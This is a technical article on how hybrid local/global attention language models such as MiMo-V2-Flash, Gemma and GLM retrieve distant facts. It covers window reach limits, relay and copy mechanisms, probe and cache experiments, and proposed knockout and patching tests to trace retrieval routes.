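| Model | Local layers | W | Reach in tokens | Context limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 18 | 128 | 2,286 | 128K |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 39 | 128 | 4,953 | 256K |
| Gemma 4 31B | 50 | 1024 | 51,150 | 256K |
| GLM-9B with half its layers local | 20 | 4096 | 81,900 | 128K |
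| Gemma 2 9B | 21 | 4096 | 85,995 | 8K |

If MiMo-V2-Flash returns a fact from 20,000 tokens back, at least one global layer must have moved it, because the local layers alone could cover only the last 15% of a 32K text and the last 2% of a 256K text. Xiaomi reports success rates of nearly 100% at these lengths, so the global layers must take part in retrieval.

The same reasoning supports weaker conclusions about Gemma 4 31B. At 32K tokens, its local layers can reach the whole text, so the RULER score of 96.8 is consistent with any route. At 128K, they cannot reach the first 61% of the text. The model still scores 96.4, so it must be retrieving most facts from that part too, which must involve a global layer.

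For Gemma 2, no test within the context limit can distinguish a relay through local layers from a direct read by a global layer. Two hops through local layers cover almost all of its 8,192 tokens, so a correct answer is compatible with either path or a mixture of the two.

In experiments on stacked windows, the useful range of a relay was between one and about six windows. Six windows are about 6,000 tokens in Gemma 4 31B, far less than the 51,150 its masks allow, so its global layers probably handle most retrieval beyond 6,000 tokens, even where the masks would allow a relay. In Gemma 2, six windows are three times the context limit, so the path information takes is most uncertain in that model.

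The limit applies only to routes that avoid the global layers. *Post-Boundary Bridge* (2026) states formally that after one global layer, every position can depend on every earlier token, and that later local layers preserve this. MiMo's first layer is global, so a fact could in principle cross 100,000 tokens there and cover the last few hundred through local layers. However, the first layer's input vectors hold little more than each token's identity. The layer can hardly pick out the contractor named on page 2, because the vectors do not yet encode who the contractor is.

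The calculation also assumes that only attention moves information. *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (2025) includes a model for which it would not work, RecurrentGemma, which has two recurrent layers for every local attention layer with W = 2048.

### What the reach limit leaves open

If MiMo-V2-Flash answers a question about a fact 20,000 tokens back, at least one of its nine global layers must have been involved. But those layers contain 576 query heads, and the score does not show which heads were used or whether they attended to the tokens where the fact was written.

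Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, describe retrieval as using two kinds of head. A gather head condenses a short segment into one token, and a later aggregate head reads that token. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) gives the example of a list with the entry "scallops:50". A gather head moves both the word and the number into the line break that follows, and the aggregate head finds the answer by attending to the line breaks. Gathering spans only a few tokens, so a local layer with W = 128 could do it. The global layer would then retrieve the number from the line break rather than from the entry itself.

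Local layers can also help a global head find the fact. *The Token Before the Value Is the Key* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) takes as its basic case a text that contains "Anna Oslo" and later "Anna" again, where the model should continue with "Oslo". The useful value is stored at "Oslo", but the query is about Anna. A local layer carries "Anna" one position forward, where it becomes part of the key at "Oslo". A global head can then match the later "Anna" to that key, so the long-distance retrieval depends on the local layer having moved information by one token.

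The copy can also be much further from the source. Cai and Cai (2026), in *Compute Globally, Materialize Locally*, let a model read that register S is online and, later, that register M mirrors S. They then removed the first statement from the KV cache and asked about M. Nothing left in the cache stated which value was correct. They repeated the test with the removed statement changed to "offline" to see whether the answer would change. The answer followed the removed statement in all 99 cases for Qwen3-8B and all 80 for Gemma 4 12B, which has 40 local and 8 global layers.

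A later token had therefore stored the result, and a model with its full cache could read it there too. This copying worked well for a choice between two states, but fell towards chance with four or eight options and failed completely for three-digit numbers. Ordinary mentions in long dialogues carried no detectable trace of a removed fact. So a model is more likely to read at or near the original fact when it has to retrieve a long number in a needle test than when it has to say whether a device is switched on.

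### A relay that works when the fact is gone

To test whether models can relay a fact at all, DeLise and Cromelin limited the cache in every layer to the latest 512 tokens, without retraining the models. Each text contained a one-token secret code, which the model had to choose from four candidates, so guessing would give 25% accuracy. As a control, they computed the last 512 tokens from scratch, which removes any information those tokens carried from earlier text.

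When the code had just left the cache, Mistral 7B still chose correctly 97% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B did so 82% of the time. Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model from Meta with a 3:1 local-to-global ratio and W = 2048, scored 100%. Two small Qwen2.5 models scored 47% and 32%.

The question takes up about ten tokens, so its first words could still attend to the code and pass it on to the last word. The scores therefore don't require information to travel through a long chain of tokens.

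Another of their experiments avoids this problem because the code had left the cache 32 to 256 tokens before the end. The filler after the code must have carried it forward before the question appeared. An instruction near the start identified the marker that would precede the code. With less than one window of filler between instruction and code, Muse Glimmer averaged 95.4% and Mistral 7B 54.2%. With at least one window between them, the averages fell to 62.9% and 39.9%, and the other three models were close to chance.

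This is good evidence that some models can relay a fact without being trained on the task, though only over distances of up to 1.5 windows. The two best models are also the only two designed with local layers. DeLise and Cromelin caution that the models also differ in size, training and numerical precision, so the pattern may have another cause. They did not trace the route the fact takes inside the models.

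The experiment cut the caches of Muse Glimmer's global layers to 512 tokens as well. With those layers intact, the same model might read the code directly instead of relying on the copies in the filler, even if the relay through those copies works.

### If perplexity barely changes, do the global layers do little?

Gemma 3's perplexity plot could be flat even if every distant fact passes through a global layer, because so few tokens depend strongly on distant text. The plot therefore doesn't show that global layers contribute little. A 1:1 model may also have several global heads that perform the same read. Moving to 7:1 would then remove the redundant heads and keep the ones the model needs.

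Qiao and colleagues tested this more directly in their 0.22B models, which have nine global layers and nine layers of another kind. At inference, they limited attention in the global layers to about 2,048 tokens. LongPPL rose sharply in every mixed model, although the different designs had almost the same ordinary loss.

The masks did not force this result. If the limit applied to each layer separately, nine such layers could together reach 9 × 2,047 = 18,423 tokens, more than the 16K context. The models evidently relied on reading distant tokens directly and had no relay across layers that could replace those reads.

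Applying the same limit to the other layers made little difference. This suggests that the recurrent layers stored little distant information that the model used. The result is uninformative for the sliding windows, because a window of 2,048 tokens or fewer already meets the limit.

### If short windows score better, have the layers divided the work?

Xiaomi attributes the success of W = 128 to local layers leaving distant text to the global ones. The scores would look the same if the narrow window instead made the local layers better at helping to retrieve distant text.

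Cheng and colleagues found some evidence for this in models with 79 million parameters and windows of 2 to 16 tokens. The model with the narrowest window learned to carry the preceding token forward earlier in training than those with wider windows. A global head needs that step to find the right key, so the benefit comes from the layers working together more closely. These windows are far narrower than Xiaomi's, though, so the effect may not extend to the choice between 128 and 512 tokens.

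The same scores could also arise if both of Xiaomi's models divided the work between local and global attention in the same way, but the global heads in the W = 512 model learned late, like the delayed retrieval heads that Qiao and colleagues observed.

Xiaomi does not report measuring which layers retrieve facts from 128 to 511 tokens back. To support its explanation, it would need to show that local layers do so in the W = 512 model and global layers do so in the other model.

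### If replacing a layer does harm, does retrieval happen there?

When a model fails at retrieval after one layer is made local, that layer may have performed a step before the final retrieval. Suppose a text contains "Anna lives in Oslo" on one page and "Oslo is in Norway" on another, and the question asks for Anna's country. One global layer, A, could fetch "Oslo", and a later one, B, could use it to fetch "Norway". Making either layer local would stop the model from answering correctly, even though only B retrieves the answer.

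The result also depends on the state of the other layers. For example, two layers might each be able to do a job alone, or they might be able to do it only together.

| Test | Either layer is enough | Both layers are needed |
|---|---|---|
| All layers global, then make A local | no loss | full loss |
| All layers local, then make A global | full gain | no gain |

Tang and colleagues choose layers by measuring each one while all the others are local. This criterion would give A and B low scores in the Oslo example, although the model needs both. A test that starts from an all-global model has the opposite weakness, because it shows no loss when a second layer can take over.

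Cheng and colleagues show that disrupting one layer can impair retrieval in a later one. In a small mixed model with W = 2, disrupting the local layer that prepares the key at the fact's position raised the loss on the answer by 1.29 nats. Restoring only the original keys in the next global layer returned the loss to its earlier level. With W = 8, the rise was 1.33 nats and the recovery was again complete. Restoring the values or the query instead recovered much less. Someone who had tested only the local layer would have placed the retrieval one layer too early.

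This particular mistake is unlikely in the GLM-9B experiment. A 4,096-token window leaves such short-range preparation intact, so the layers the search kept global must do something over longer distances. That could still be an intermediate step, such as retrieving "Oslo".

### Retrieval heads and other internal measurements

Wu and colleagues introduced the term "retrieval head" in 2024 for attention heads that retrieve information from the context, and treated these heads as having a single role. Bick and colleagues later divided that role into gathering and aggregating. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) identifies the active heads separately for each text and question, and tests them by switching heads off in Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. If the active heads change with the text, a fixed list from one needle test will miss some of them. These Llama and Qwen models have only global layers,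 so we can't tell from these results how retrieval is split between local and global layers in a mixed model.

The best evidence on mixed models comes from another experiment by Qiao and colleagues. For each layer, they trained a simple classifier to identify the needle from that layer's output vector for the last token of a needle question. In the mixed models, accuracy rose almost entirely at the global layers in the middle of the stack. The local and recurrent layers between them added little and sometimes lowered it. In the all-global control, accuracy rose steadily across the middle layers.

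This makes it unlikely that local layers usually carry the needle to the last token. But the classifier reads only that position. If a local layer had copied the needle to a nearby line break, accuracy at the last token would not have risen until a global head attended to the line break. The experiment therefore identifies which layers carry the needle to the last token, but not which position they copy it from.

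A classifier can also find information that the model doesn't use. Cai and Cai tried 16 ways of wording the statement that links one register to another. For every wording, a classifier recovered the state from the stored values at that statement with at least 99% accuracy. The models themselves answered correctly 39% to 98% of the time, depending on the wording.

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) surveys all 208 heads of Gemma 2 2B for induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. The strongest is in layer 15, and other strong ones are in layers 4, 17 and 22. Gemma 2 alternates local and global layers, and these heads are in both odd and even layers, so both types contain induction heads. A local head can do the same job as a global one when the repeated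 text falls within 4,096 tokens. The survey does not establish which heads handle repeated text further away.

The claim that most heads specialise in nearby text rests partly on compression experiments. *Fast KV Compaction via Attention Matching* describes one on Qwen3-4B, an all-global model. The team compressed the cache of every KV head to 5% of its size, then varied the cache size of one head at a time. More space helped a lot for some heads and not at all for others. The ranking of heads stayed similar across ten articles, and the same pattern appeared in a set of patient records.

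This clearly shows that heads differ in how much they need to store. It is weaker evidence about distance, because a head that reads one sentence 5,000 tokens back also needs little of the cache. If the compressed cache keeps that sentence, the head will look insensitive to compression even though it attends only to distant tokens.

*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues, 2026) compared attention in Gemma 3 4B and Llama-3-8B. The researchers hid a secret code among 20, 50 or 100 sentences and recorded how much attention the final token gave to each sentence, averaged over all layers and heads. In Gemma, attention was highest at the two ends of the shorter texts, but with 100 sentences it showed a sharp step. Llama, which has only global layers, showed a smooth curve at every length. Gemma found the code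 in all 30 trials.

The step probably comes directly from the masks. By the lengths Ghaffari and colleagues give, 50 sentences are about 675 tokens and 100 are about 1,350, so only the longest text exceeds Gemma's window of 1,024. If the 5:1 pattern repeats through Gemma's 34 layers, 29 are local and give no weight to roughly the first quarter of that text. The average would drop there regardless of which heads retrieved the code. They warn that their comparison does not isolate the mix of layers as the cause, because the two models also differ in size, training and tokenisation.

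None of these studies traces a fact from its source to the answer in Gemma 3, Gemma 4 or MiMo.

### Experiments that would identify the route

*Deneb-Vritra* (2026) describes two kinds of intervention that could do this. Attention knockout blocks attention between chosen pairs of positions in chosen layers, and activation patching tests which internal vectors restore a prediction. A team could start with two knockouts, using facts that lie more than one window before the question.

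A global block prevents the question and answer tokens from attending to the sentence with the fact in any global layer. It leaves the local layers unchanged.

In a local cut, the team picks a boundary in the filler between the fact and the question, and in the local layers prevents tokens after the boundary from attending to tokens before it. One boundary is enough because any relay through local layers has to cross it. The boundary should be far from both the fact and the question so that the local layers can still prepare keys and gather words within a sentence.

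The table shows whether the model should still answer correctly under each likely route.

| Route | Global block | Local cut | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A global head reads the fact directly | no | yes | no |
| Local layers relay the fact all the way | yes | no | no |
| Direct read and relay, either of them enough | yes | yes | no |
| Local layers make a copy, and a global head reads it | yes | only if the cut lies after the copy | only if the cut lies after the copy |
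| A global head makes a copy, and another reads it | yes | yes | yes |

If local layers make the copy, moving the boundary would show roughly where the copy is. If the model still answers correctly after both interventions, the team can extend the block on global attention to every later token, so that no global head can copy the fact. Each test also needs a control that blocks an equally long filler sentence, because softmax redistributes the blocked weight to other tokens, and this alone could disrupt the model.

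Patching would locate the copies more precisely. The team would run the model on two texts that differ only in the fact, such as a code of 4172 in one and 9385 in the other. It would then replace the vector at one intermediate token in the first run with the corresponding vector from the second. If the answer switches to 9385, that token carries the code at that layer. Patching keys and values separately in the global layers would show whether a token helps the head find the fact or supplies its content.

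*Deneb-Vritra* notes that the conclusions of such studies can change with the metric and the altered input used. The team should therefore report accuracy and the change in the probability of the right answer, and repeat the test with several kinds of altered input.

The distances should fall on both sides of the reach limit. Cheng and colleagues did this on a very small scale, in a model with W = 2 and three local layers before the first global one. These local layers can carry information three positions. Through them, changing the token three positions before the fact had an effect, but changing the token four positions before it had exactly none. In models with wider windows, changing the token four positions before the fact also had an effect.

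A team could test realistic windows with two of the 24-layer models from the proposed grid, both with a 5:1 ratio, one with W = 128 and the other with W = 512. Each has 20 local layers, which together reach 2,540 tokens in the first model and 10,220 in the second. At a distance of 5,000 tokens, a pure relay through local layers is possible only in the W = 512 model, although both models have four global layers. Tests at 600 and 2,000 tokens would cover the range in which relays have worked, and at 20,000 tokens information could not cross the distance in either model without a global layer. Repeating the tests at 1:1 and 3:1 with the same window would show whether the route changes when more global layers are available.

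The knockouts can be run on existing models, since the weights of Gemma 4 and MiMo are public. Suitable distances would be 20,000 and 80,000 tokens for Gemma 4 31B, and 4,000 and 20,000 tokens for MiMo-V2-Flash.

Xiaomi's W = 128 and W = 512 models would allow a direct test of its explanation: place a fact 300 tokens before the question and block attention in the global layers. If the wider window has taken over part of the global layers' work, the block should do little harm to the W = 512 model's answers but ruin those of the W = 128 model. If both models fail, the global layers retrieve the fact in both, and widening the window has not changed which layers do this at that distance.
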